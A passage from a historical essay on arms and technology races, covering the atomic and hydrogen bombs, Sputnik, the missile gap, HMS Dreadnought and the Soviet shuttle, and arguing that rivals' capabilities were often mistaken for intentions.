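In December 1938, experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany led to the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The New York Review of Books counts this among the good reasons Allied scientists had to worry that Germany was ahead. In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. According to an official history published by the U.S. Army (1957), scientists also warned the government that German experiments were already under way, and the American work began that October with "a very modest appropriation".

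The United States spent heavily on the bomb only after Roosevelt approved the program in October 1941. By then a British committee of physicists, known as MAUD, had reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. American officials had known about the German danger for two years but had spent little before they had this assurance from an ally, so fear of a rival was not enough by itself. The United States also entered the war two months after Roosevelt's approval. The American effort, which became known as the Manhattan Project, eventually cost two billion dollars.

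Germany meanwhile decided against a project of this kind. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, dates Hitler's decision to June 1942 and gives three reasons. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German project, couldn't guarantee that a fission explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

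The Germans don't seem to have feared an American bomb. Ten of their physicists were in British custody at Farm Hall, an English manor, when they heard about Hiroshima. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how the news astounded them, because they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. Neither side could see the other's work. The Americans hurried because they assumed they were behind, a reason the Germans didn't have.

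American officials were slow to accept that there was no German bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany wouldn't get one, but they made little effort to alert their American colleagues and failed to convince them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no significant program. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on Vince Houghton's history *The Nuclear Spies*, Joshua Rovner finds this understandable, arguing that a false alarm did the Allies little harm, whereas missing a real German bomb could have done them enormous harm. The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the invading armies to capture German laboratories and physicists, eventually confirmed that Germany had no bomb.

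### Carrying on without the rival

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he was shocked in March 1944 to hear Groves say over dinner that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By then Rotblat doubted that his presence was justified, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut to the bomb, he said in a statement reprinted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009). When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had long since given up on building one, he resigned. Belfield quotes the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg as saying that Rotblat was the only scientist who did.

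The project carried on at the same pace. According to Timothy McDonnell's contribution to the roundtable, only the reason for it changed, as officials began to think of the Soviet Union as a future adversary. The United States was also still at war with Japan, and planners had a list of Japanese targets by the end of 1944. Spending had peaked that year at about 0.4 percent of American GDP, so much of the money was already gone, and finishing a project costs less than starting one. Fear of Germany therefore helps explain why the United States began the project, but not why it finished.

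Belfield concludes that there was no real race. The Manhattan Project was not needed to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and in his view the scientists who campaigned for it mainly caused nuclear weapons to be built earlier, perhaps by a decade. A government at peace would have struggled to justify the cost, and the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because it stole so much from the Americans. He suggests that international control might have had a much better chance if the bomb had been built after Stalin's death in 1953.

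Christian Ruhl, another researcher on catastrophic risks, replied that this was partly hindsight. In 1942 it was still possible that a murderous totalitarian regime would get the bomb first, and he thinks that going ahead was right given that uncertainty. Belfield agreed that the decision was defensible at the time, but said that accurate information would have been useful in 1942 or 1943 and that the truth made strikingly little difference once it arrived. The two then wrote *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In it, they call the fear mistaken but say the scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942.

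The remaining difference between their positions depends on how much harm a needless project would do. Suppose a German monopoly would be a loss of 100, and an American bomb would prevent that loss entirely. If the project uses up only 5 in money and labor, it is worth starting whenever the chance of a German bomb is above 5 percent, and few of the physicists in 1942 would have disputed that it was. If bringing nuclear weapons into the world early does another 40 of harm, the chance has to be above 45 percent. By the end of 1944 the chance was too low to justify the project in either case, at least as a defense against Germany.

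The size of that harm depends partly on how much sooner the bomb came. Belfield's figure of a decade is a guess. He argues that it is plausible because no government would have spent so much without the war and the scientists' campaign. But physicists in several countries understood fission by 1940, and Britain had decided to build a bomb by September 1941. Britain's decision shows that the American scientists weren't the only people who could have started a race, though it doesn't show what would have happened without the fear of Germany, since British officials felt it too.

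### What the Soviet Union knew before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists had the idea of an atomic bomb before the United States built one. In February 1941, Maslov (1941) wrote to the People's Commissar of Defence proposing the military use of atomic energy, drawing on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. The German invasion that June interrupted this work. In September, a Soviet agent in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of historian David Holloway's book of the same name.

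Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the Soviet forces, reached a similar conclusion in 1942 without any spies. According to Scientific Russia, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign scientific journals and inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. This illustrates the weakness Bostrom saw in secrecy, that hiding an idea can reveal that it is valuable. Flyorov sent calculations and a sketch of a bomb to Igor Kurchatov, under whom he had worked before the war. When Kurchatov didn't answer, he wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies were already reporting on the Western projects, so the missing articles may have had no effect on decisions in Moscow.

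On 28 September 1942 Stalin's war cabinet, the State Committee of Defence, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on uranium and to report within about six months on whether a bomb was possible. The effort was small. According to a progress report by the Council of the People's Commissars (1943), the new laboratory existed by February, but one of the installations for separating uranium, due in January, was still only a draft. In September 1944 Kurchatov, by then the project's scientific director, wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, describing a "colossal development" of the work abroad and calling the situation at home "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin assigned Beria to oversee the project that December.

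By this time the Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, reported that the United States planned to test a bomb on 10 July 1945 and to use it against Japan if the test succeeded. Two things held them back. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, points out that a country fighting for survival against Germany couldn't spend heavily on an uncertain project. And according to a secret police officer whom Holloway cites, Beria suspected that the intelligence was disinformation, meant to trick the Soviet Union into wasting its resources.

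### What Hiroshima changed

The American bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Fourteen days later the Soviet war cabinet issued a new decree (State Defense Committee, 1945). Comparing it with the cabinet's 1942 decree shows how much the project had grown.

| | September 1942 | August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Report on whether a bomb or uranium fuel is possible | Develop and produce an atomic bomb |
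| In charge | Academy of Sciences | A Special Committee chaired by Beria, with a new directorate under it |
| Scale | A special laboratory and enough uranium-235 for physical research | A uranium industry, with mines at home and abroad |
| Money | No separate budget specified | A special category in the state budget |
| Priority | Deadlines for several institutes and one factory | No outside body may interfere or ask for information |

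The decree also moved the minister for munitions, Boris Vannikov, to the atomic project full time, and gave Beria control of all foreign intelligence on the bomb. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." By 1950 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project, many of them prisoners.

The timing strongly suggests that Hiroshima triggered the expansion, although the end of the war in Europe in May made it affordable by freeing workers and money. Soviet leaders had still shown no urgency on the eve of the American test in July, and they issued the decree while Stalin was deciding whether to invade northern Japan.

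Hiroshima's main effect on the Soviet bomb project was to convince the country's leaders that the weapon worked, though it taught Soviet physicists little about how to build one. Beria could suspect that a spy's report was a trick, but he could not doubt that a city had been destroyed. The bombing also showed how important the weapon was, which Holloway argues Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Molotov, had not understood before.

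The bombing of Hiroshima gave Stalin news about both the technology and his American rival, and historians disagree about how he interpreted it. Holloway, in *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, says that Stalin saw the bombing as an attempt to intimidate the Soviet Union. On this account, the danger for him was the American monopoly, and a Soviet bomb was the obvious remedy. Radchenko thinks that Stalin was less impressed by the bomb's military usefulness and wanted it as the mark of a great power. In November 1945 Stalin told a Polish communist leader that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars, though Radchenko acknowledges that he may have been bluffing. On either account, a similar bomb in the hands of a small, friendly country would have worried Stalin less.

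The Soviet Union was four years behind but did not give up. In the patent races, a distant follower quits because coming second is worth little, but being the second country to build an atomic bomb was still valuable because it ended the other side's monopoly. Information from Fuchs also made the American lead look less frightening. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union.

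### How much sooner the Soviet bomb came

Once Stalin wanted a bomb quickly, the stolen information became much more useful. Fuchs had described implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates, and supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its main dimensions. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) calls the amount of detail in the documents that Russian intelligence released in 1992 extraordinary. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues where the ideas came from, so he proposed them in seminars as promising lines of research. In January 1946 Stalin told him to work quickly and crudely rather than look for a specifically Russian route to the bomb.

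The United States also gave some information away. Six days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It described how the Americans had produced uranium-235 and plutonium, but left out implosion and most engineering details. Even without instructions, Soviet engineers choosing between several expensive methods benefited from knowing which ones had worked. A Russian translation appeared within months.

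The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, Soviet scientists could have had a bomb ready in 1951 or 1952 without help from spies, so espionage saved them about two or three years. The estimate is believable because Soviet physicists had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction by 1941, and they later developed thermonuclear weapons independently.

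This estimate removes the spies but leaves Hiroshima in place, so it doesn't measure the effect of the demonstration. Without Hiroshima, the Soviet project would probably have stayed small for longer, and a project at its 1944 scale couldn't have produced a bomb in 1949. But Fuchs would have kept reporting, and an American arsenal would have become harder to dismiss as a trick. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had kept him informed. The demonstration therefore seems to have brought forward the all-out effort rather than created the ambition for a bomb. Nobody can say with confidence how many months or years earlier the effort began as a result.

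### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test showed American officials that they had misjudged their rival, though it didn't show them how to build anything. In July 1949 the CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union couldn't build a bomb before mid-1951, and Houghton describes a wider consensus that the earliest probable date was 1953. Several scientists and diplomats, however, had said in 1945 that the Soviets might have one by 1949. When American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson at first refused to believe the evidence.

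The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", in which an atomic bomb ignites deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Scientists had known of the idea since the war. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) describes a memorandum of September 1944 in which two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned of hydrogen bombs and a global arms race. But there was little support for developing one until the Soviet test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. President Truman apparently first heard of the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

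The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisory committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. All eight members present opposed going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to renounce it for the time being, whatever the Soviet Union did. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it almost a weapon of genocide, but wanted to renounce it only if the Soviet Union did the same.

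In November the five commissioners set out the choice for Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum sent to him by their chairman, David Lilienthal. They agreed on most of the facts. The weapon would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. It had a better than even chance of working and would take at least three years to develop. The Soviet Union knew the principles and could probably build one in about the same time. By 1956 the new bombs might let American forces destroy little more area than they could if the same effort went into ordinary atomic bombs.

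The commissioners voted three to two against developing the Super. Lilienthal argued that the existing arsenal was already a deterrent, and that building the Super would persuade much of the world that the United States had given up on peace. Henry Smyth, now a commissioner, doubted that it would bring a military advantage even if the Soviet Union built one too. He also thought a decision not to proceed would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The majority wanted Truman to announce his restraint publicly, and Smyth suggested combining the announcement with an offer of new negotiations.

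Gordon Dean, one of the two in the minority, answered that renouncing the Super would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He wrote that it might also shake Western Europe's confidence and would have no good effect on the Kremlin. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to try secret diplomacy first and, if that failed and the military agreed, to build the bomb.

Much of the disagreement was about the risk of starting late. The commissioners believed they could detect a first Soviet hydrogen test, so the United States could wait and start work only if the Soviet Union succeeded. But development would take at least three years, so the Soviet Union would be the only country with the weapon for about that long. Lilienthal found this tolerable because the United States could already devastate the Soviet Union in reply with atomic bombs. Dean did not, partly because of the effect on allies and the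 American public, who might not share Lilienthal's calm.

Truman made his decision on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. By a well-known account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could do it, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman (1950) told the commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible and said he would announce the work publicly. British police then arrested Fuchs, who had taken part in early discussions of the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos. According to The New York Review of Books, a secret order for an all-out effort followed in early March.

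Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the hydrogen bomb, not whether they were trying to or what they would gain from it. The Soviet atomic test mattered because it made it credible that they could. Ability alone is a very low standard for action, because a leader who builds everything a rival could build will race against any capable rival, including one that would have held back.

McDonnell disagrees, arguing in the roundtable that the Soviet test did not contribute to Truman's decision. He points out that in July 1949, before the test, Truman had commissioned a study on accelerating the atomic program, and that the study described the acceleration as a continuation of existing plans, not a reply to the Soviet Union. But the passages he quotes concern atomic bombs. In their memorandum on the Super, the commissioners begin by explaining that they had been reviewing their whole program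 since the discovery of the Soviet explosion. McDonnell also accepts that Truman gave special weight to the possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, which was much easier to imagine after the August 1949 test. The test probably sped up the decision, but Congress and the military were pressing for new weapons, so Truman might well have made it later anyway.

This time the fear had a basis, because Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement. The United States tested its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller one of a different design nine months later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet device, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the plan to hold back and watch would have given the Soviet Union a temporary lead. Lilienthal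 could still have been right, since he thought the United States could tolerate such a lead.

### States that saw the bomb and did not build it

Every government learned about Hiroshima, but most never tried to build a bomb. Many couldn't have, so the countries that took an interest and then stopped are more telling. Philipp Bleek's chronology *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons. Of these, 17 went on to pursue them and 10 acquired them, including the United States and South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. About two-thirds of the countries that showed an interest never acquired a bomb.

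Sweden was among the most capable of them. Its defense research institute began to study atomic weapons soon after Hiroshima, and by the late 1950s the country had enough scientists, uranium and reactor plans to make a bomb a realistic option. The commander of the armed forces wanted one. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the government kept postponing the decision while letting some research continue. Officers also came to see that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and gave up the option. It was formally neutral, but its leaders could reasonably expect American help against a Soviet attack, which made it less risky to go without a bomb.

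Canada came closer to the technology than almost any other country. Its scientists took part in the wartime project, and it had a small reactor running in September 1945. It knew that a bomb was feasible and a good deal about how to make one, but it never started its own weapons program. The United States was its closest ally, so the American lead did not threaten it, which makes Canada the closest of these cases to a demonstration without a rival.

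An ally's protection isn't a complete explanation, because Britain and France were American allies too. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947, after Congress had cut off wartime cooperation, and tested one in 1952. France tested its first in 1960. Both had been great powers and wanted a weapon that didn't depend on American consent. That motive is closer to the one Radchenko attributes to Stalin than to fear of an attack.

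The countries that built the bomb usually had a powerful enemy, doubted that anyone would defend them, or thought their standing required it. They also had governments willing to pay for it. None of this depended on learning that a bomb was possible, which everyone had known since 1945. Later programs often followed events in their own region. India's interest in a bomb grew sharply after China's first test in 1964. Pakistan began its program in 1972, after losing a war to India and two years before India's first nuclear test.

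## Battleships, satellites, missiles and space shuttles

The United States and the Soviet Union built their first atomic bombs in secret, but both announced in advance that they would launch satellites. Each government could therefore respond to the other's plans as well as its launches. Most accounts date the space race from 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The historian Asif Siddiqi argues from declassified documents that the race began earlier (Fordham News, 2017).

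### How each side prompted the other

Sergei Korolev, who designed the Soviet Union's long-range missiles, wanted a satellite long before his government did. In May 1954 the government ordered him to develop the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Six days later he sent officials a satellite proposal by his friend Mikhail Tikhonravov, along with material on American satellite work. They allowed only some theoretical research.

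According to *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017), Korolev then sought publicity by flooding the Soviet press with articles about space travel. One article, published in a Moscow evening newspaper on 16 April 1955, announced a commission on interplanetary travel. The commission had no power to build anything and the country had no satellite program, but American newspapers and the CIA took the article as a sign that the Soviets were racing to launch a satellite.

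Five weeks later the National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955), a policy paper for President Eisenhower, cited the commission as evidence of Soviet work on a satellite. It proposed spending about $20 million on a small American one, to fly during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research program from July 1957 to December 1958. The paper predicted "considerable prestige" for whichever country was first. Another aim was to test the principle of "freedom of space", that a satellite may pass over any country without permission, which would later be useful for spy satellites. American scientists had been pressing for a satellite anyway, and Siddiqi thinks worry about a Soviet launch was one of Eisenhower's reasons for approving it, but not the main one.

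The White House announced the plan on 29 July 1955. A week later, Korolev and two senior officials wrote to the Soviet leaders, Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin. *Note of M. V. Khrunichev, V. M. Riabikov, and S. P. Korolev* (1955) began with the American press reports and proposed launching a satellite of up to two tons on an R-7 in 1957 or 1958, for at most 250 million rubles plus the cost of the rocket. Korolev enclosed a folder of translated American articles. The party's ruling body approved the idea on 8 August, ten days after the American announcement.

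This is unusually good evidence that one side's news influenced the other, because officials had shown little interest in nearly the same proposal a year earlier, and the new letter cites the American announcement. The R-7 was also closer to completion by then, which made the satellite easier to approve. But the approval didn't commit the leaders to much. The CPSU Central Committee Presidium's *On the Creation of an Artificial Satellite of the Earth* (1955) called for a detailed plan within six weeks, yet the Presidium never considered the first draft, and there was no full program until January 1956. The American announcement may have mattered more because it gave Korolev a date to beat. Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* describes a meeting in August 1955 at which Korolev proposed launching just before the Geophysical Year began.

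A false report then led Korolev to change the satellite's design. In September 1956 the U.S. Army tested a Jupiter-C rocket with a dummy upper stage full of sand, and Korolev heard that the Americans had tried and failed to launch a satellite. His own satellite, a laboratory of more than a ton, was behind schedule, and the R-7's engines were too weak to lift it. Tikhonravov suggested a far lighter one with little more than a radio and batteries. Mstislav Keldysh, the scientist in charge of the original satellite, opposed the change, but in January 1957 Korolev asked the government for permission, citing the supposed American attempt, and got it within six weeks. He later brought the launch forward from 6 to 4 October because an American was due to present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" on the 6th, and he suspected a launch would accompany it.

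The laboratory reached orbit in May 1958, two months after the U.S. Navy's Vanguard rocket, the official American entry, launched its first satellite. If Korolev had stuck to his original design, the United States might well have been first, though his engineers would also have had more time to finish the laboratory. The first Soviet satellite, which frightened the Americans, probably launched several months earlier because of a mistaken Soviet fear of falling behind.

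### What Eisenhower knew

Sputnik did not surprise the American government. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October, Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said that his analysts had predicted in November 1956 that the Soviets could launch a satellite any time after November 1957, about a month later than they did. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, saw an advantage in the launch, because Sputnik had flown over practically every country without protest and so had helped to establish the freedom of space. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against drawing American scientists into a race to do everything before the Russians, and Eisenhower told everyone present to stand by the existing plan.

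The day before, in *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1957) had said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions about security, "not one iota". He said nobody had ever considered the American program a race or asked for a nickel to speed it up. He conceded that the Soviets had gained a psychological advantage and that Sputnik proved they had a very powerful rocket.

Much of his confidence came from photographs taken by U-2 spy planes, which had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956. He could not mention them in public. Other Americans knew that Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, compared with about 21 for Vanguard's satellite, and that a rocket able to lift it could probably carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The Soviet Union had announced a successful ICBM test in August, but few Americans believed it. Sputnik was harder to dismiss than a report, as Hiroshima had been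 for the Soviet leaders.

The alarm grew over the next two months. In November the Soviets launched a half-ton satellite with a dog inside, and on 6 December the first Vanguard rocket to carry a satellite rose a few feet and exploded. One newspaper's headline was "Kaputnik!", according to Physics World. Yet the political analyst Samuel Lubell, who studied public opinion at the time, found no sign of panic or hysteria. Politicians and journalists seem to have been more frightened than voters were. Eisenhower's opponents in Congress, led by Senator Lyndon Johnson, could also use the story against him, and Johnson opened hearings in November.

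The Soviet leaders also learned from the American reaction how valuable the demonstration was. Khrushchev said later that he congratulated the engineers and calmly went to bed, and *Pravda* did not make the launch its main story the next morning. The leaders treated the satellite as a triumph only when they saw the uproar abroad. Khrushchev then wanted another in time for the anniversary of the revolution, a month away.

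### What the alarm paid for

Within a year the United States had a new military research agency (ARPA), a civilian space agency (NASA) and the National Defense Education Act. Federal spending on science and space rose steeply.

| | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | About $40 million for 1958 | $134 million for 1959 |
| NASA and its predecessor, an aviation research agency | About $100 million a year | $331 million for 1959, $964 million for 1961 and $5.1 billion for 1964 |
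| National Defense Education Act | None | About $1 billion over four years |
| Highest defense priority | Ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles, missile defense and satellites |

Sputnik did little to speed up the first American satellite. In November 1957 the government let the Army prepare a launch alongside the Navy's, and the Army's Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958. The Navy's Vanguard followed on 17 March, so judging by these dates, the Army's launch put an American satellite in orbit about six weeks sooner. The Army could have launched much earlier. Time's *Project Vanguard* reported that Army engineers claimed to need only a month's notice, and that the administration had neither used them nor hurried Vanguard. In 1954, when Defense Secretary Charles Wilson was asked whether he was concerned that the Russians might be first, he replied, "I wouldn't care if they did."

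Most of the other projects also had origins before Sputnik. The United States had been building ICBMs at top priority since 1955, and Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* records that the government extended that priority to satellites and missile defense in January 1958. The Air Force had wanted reconnaissance satellites for years. Four months after Sputnik, two advisers brought Eisenhower a new version that would take photographs and drop them to earth in a capsule, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958). This became the Corona program. ARPA grew partly out of long-standing rivalry between the armed services. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) shows that ten days after Sputnik the new defense secretary, Neil McElroy, was already thinking of taking missile defense research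 away from the services because of that rivalry.

The alarm mattered more to the education act. Its sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both of Alabama, had wanted federal aid for students for years, but earlier bills had failed because of disputes over segregation, church schools and federal control. Putting "defense" in the title made the bill much harder to oppose. Generals also took advantage of the alarm. James Gavin, who ran Army research, complained that he had asked for $519 million for missiles and received $374 million. His complaint reached the president, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting*. The shock usually brought money and votes to existing ambitions that others had been blocking, although people who now speak of a "Sputnik moment", in AI and other fields, imply that it created the ambitions.

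NASA's budget grew most after 1961, under President Kennedy. At the October 1957 meeting, an adviser, Arthur Larson, had asked Eisenhower whether the United States should plan to be first with a manned satellite or a trip to the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, and a few days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked his advisers for a space program that the United States could win. They recommended a Moon landing, which was so far beyond either country's rockets that the Soviet lead would matter little. Kennedy was trying to leapfrog the Soviets, as followers in the patent-race models do when they can.

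Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, but the Soviet government did not commit to landing a cosmonaut there until August 1964. By then NASA was spending $5 billion a year.

### The missile gap

Sputnik also made Soviet boasts about weapons more believable. Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American officials, politicians and journalists argued over how many he would have. The supposed Soviet lead was called the *missile gap*.

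| Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate, August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| The columnist Joseph Alsop, October 1959 | 1,500 by 1963 |
| U.S. Air Force, January 1960 | More than 800 possible by 1963 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | 25 at most |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 estimate gave the number of missiles that Soviet industry could build if the leaders chose to. As with the hydrogen bomb, Americans treated what their rival could do as a guide to what it would do. The Soviet leaders had decided against building large numbers of R-7s. The missile took up to 20 hours to prepare, and its launch sites were too big to hide, so bombers could have destroyed it on the ground. It was much better for launching satellites than for fighting a war. Sputnik showed that the rocket worked, but people took it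 as evidence of a missile arsenal that the Soviet Union did not have.

The U-2 photographs had shown very few missiles, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union, and generals could argue that the rest were elsewhere. Eisenhower would not publish the photographs. Kennedy, then a senator, made the missile gap a theme of his presidential campaign and kept raising it after official briefings in July 1960. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that it favored the United States. That summer the Corona satellites, a program started partly because of the alarm over Sputnik, confirmed that the United States was not behind.

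The build-up went ahead anyway. In March 1961, weeks after McNamara's remark, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 larger Titans and 656 missiles on submarines. President Johnson said that year, "We were building things we didn't need to build." The missile gap can't account for all of these weapons, since the Minuteman and submarine programs had begun under Eisenhower. But there were several reasons why better intelligence didn't lead to a smaller force. A missile ordered in 1961 would face the Soviet forces of 1965, which no satellite could photograph yet. The Air Force had also asked for far more than 1,000 Minutemen, so that number already seemed restrained. In an often-told story, advisers told Kennedy that 450 Minutemen would do as well as the 950 McNamara was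 requesting. McNamara agreed, but said that 950 was the fewest he could propose to Congress and survive politically.

The Soviet Union was actually the one behind, and a senior Pentagon official ended Khrushchev's bluff by saying so in a speech in October 1961. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. From the mid-1960s his successors built ICBMs so quickly that they overtook the United States by about 1970.

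### Whether the two sides were reacting to each other

In the years after the missile gap, American defense secretaries usually underestimated how many new weapons the Soviet Union would deploy. In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter examined 51 predictions that two secretaries had given Congress about Soviet weapons whose deployment had not visibly begun. The eventual number was above the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and above the top in 42. On average the Soviet Union added at least twice as many missiles as the secretaries had expected. These results contradicted the belief, held by many Americans at the time, that governments always overestimate their rivals and so build too much.

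The forecasts behind these 51 mistakes overlap, so officials who missed one large Soviet build-up would repeat the error in each year's report. The mistakes still refute the claim that Americans always guessed too high. Officials may have overcorrected after being badly wrong in the other direction.

Wohlstetter also doubted that forecasts of a rival's strength, whether correct or inflated, compel a government to respond. McNamara gave the growth of Soviet missile forces as his reason for not building a full defense of American cities, since the Soviets could have overwhelmed it. In the 1950s, a low estimate of Soviet missile progress had led the United States to spend heavily on air defense, because it expected bombers to remain the main threat. He thought a government's response depends on whether the effort seems worth what it would have to give up.

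He also asked whether there had been a race at all. A country that is racing should at least be increasing its forces and budgets quickly, and American spending on strategic weapons had mostly fallen since the mid-1950s. Starting there helps his case, because the bomber force was then at its most expensive. The decline also doesn't show what the Soviets were doing. Their build-up looks very much like a follower responding to an American lead, while the Americans stopped adding ICBMs once they had 1,054, so only one side may have been racing.

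### HMS Dreadnought

The missile gap resembled a scare in Britain fifty years earlier. In 1906 the Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and steam turbines that made it faster than any of them. Britain had roughly twice as many older battleships as Germany, but the new ship made them all second-rate. If Britain's lead had been 20 ships, Germany would have needed five years to erase it by building four a year, even if Britain had built none. After *Dreadnought*, Germany had to match only Britain's new ships.

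Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, knew that *Dreadnought* would reduce the value of Britain's existing fleet, but he went ahead because other countries were close behind. The U.S. Congress had authorized two ships with a similar arrangement of guns in 1905, and Japan had begun one. If the old fleet was about to lose its value anyway, Britain was better off going first. Preempting its rivals gained Britain some time. Germany laid down no battleships for almost two years while its designers worked out an answer, and it had to widen the Kiel Canal to let bigger ships through. The naval race was already under way before *Dreadnought*, as Germany had passed its main fleet-building laws in 1898 and 1900.

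In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. British ministers came to believe that it was also secretly ordering guns and armor in advance. In March 1909 they warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine. One source of the alarm was H. H. Mulliner, the managing director of an arms company that wanted naval orders. The Admiralty asked for six new ships that year, and the ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public campaign, and news that Austria and Italy were building dreadnoughts too, the government ordered eight.

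### The Soviet shuttle

In 1972 President Nixon approved the space shuttle, a reusable spacecraft that NASA said would make launches cheap. Soviet analysts, some of them at an institute that Keldysh directed, could not make sense of the figures. The Americans spoke of as many as 60 flights a year, far more than they needed to launch their satellites. The shuttle could also bring 15 tons back from orbit, and the analysts could not think of anything the Americans would want to bring back. It would be able to take off from a military base in California, and they worried that it could swoop over Moscow and drop a bomb with little warning. They reasoned that the shuttle's real purpose had to be military, since the civilian case made no sense to them.

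The Soviet government ordered its own shuttle, Buran, in February 1976, five years before the American one flew. The government set out to match the main capabilities of the American design so that the Soviet Union would be ready for whatever use the Americans had found for it. Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and the program ended in 1993.

The analysts had the figures right but misunderstood the reason for them. NASA had promised cheap and frequent flights to get the project approved, and it never managed more than nine in a year. The suspicion of a military purpose had some basis, since the U.S. Air Force had influenced the shuttle's size and wings and meant to use it for military satellites. As with the German bomb, even a small chance of the worst outcome could justify a precaution. But copying the whole system was an odd precaution against an unknown use. A Soviet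 shuttle would not have stopped an American one from bombing Moscow, and the same reasoning would have justified copying any expensive American project that the analysts didn't understand.

### The supersonic airliner

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. On 4 June 1963 Pan American, the leading American international airline, announced that it had reserved Concordes. President Kennedy proposed an American supersonic airliner the next day. Boeing won the contract with a design larger and faster than Concorde, and the government agreed to pay most of the development cost.

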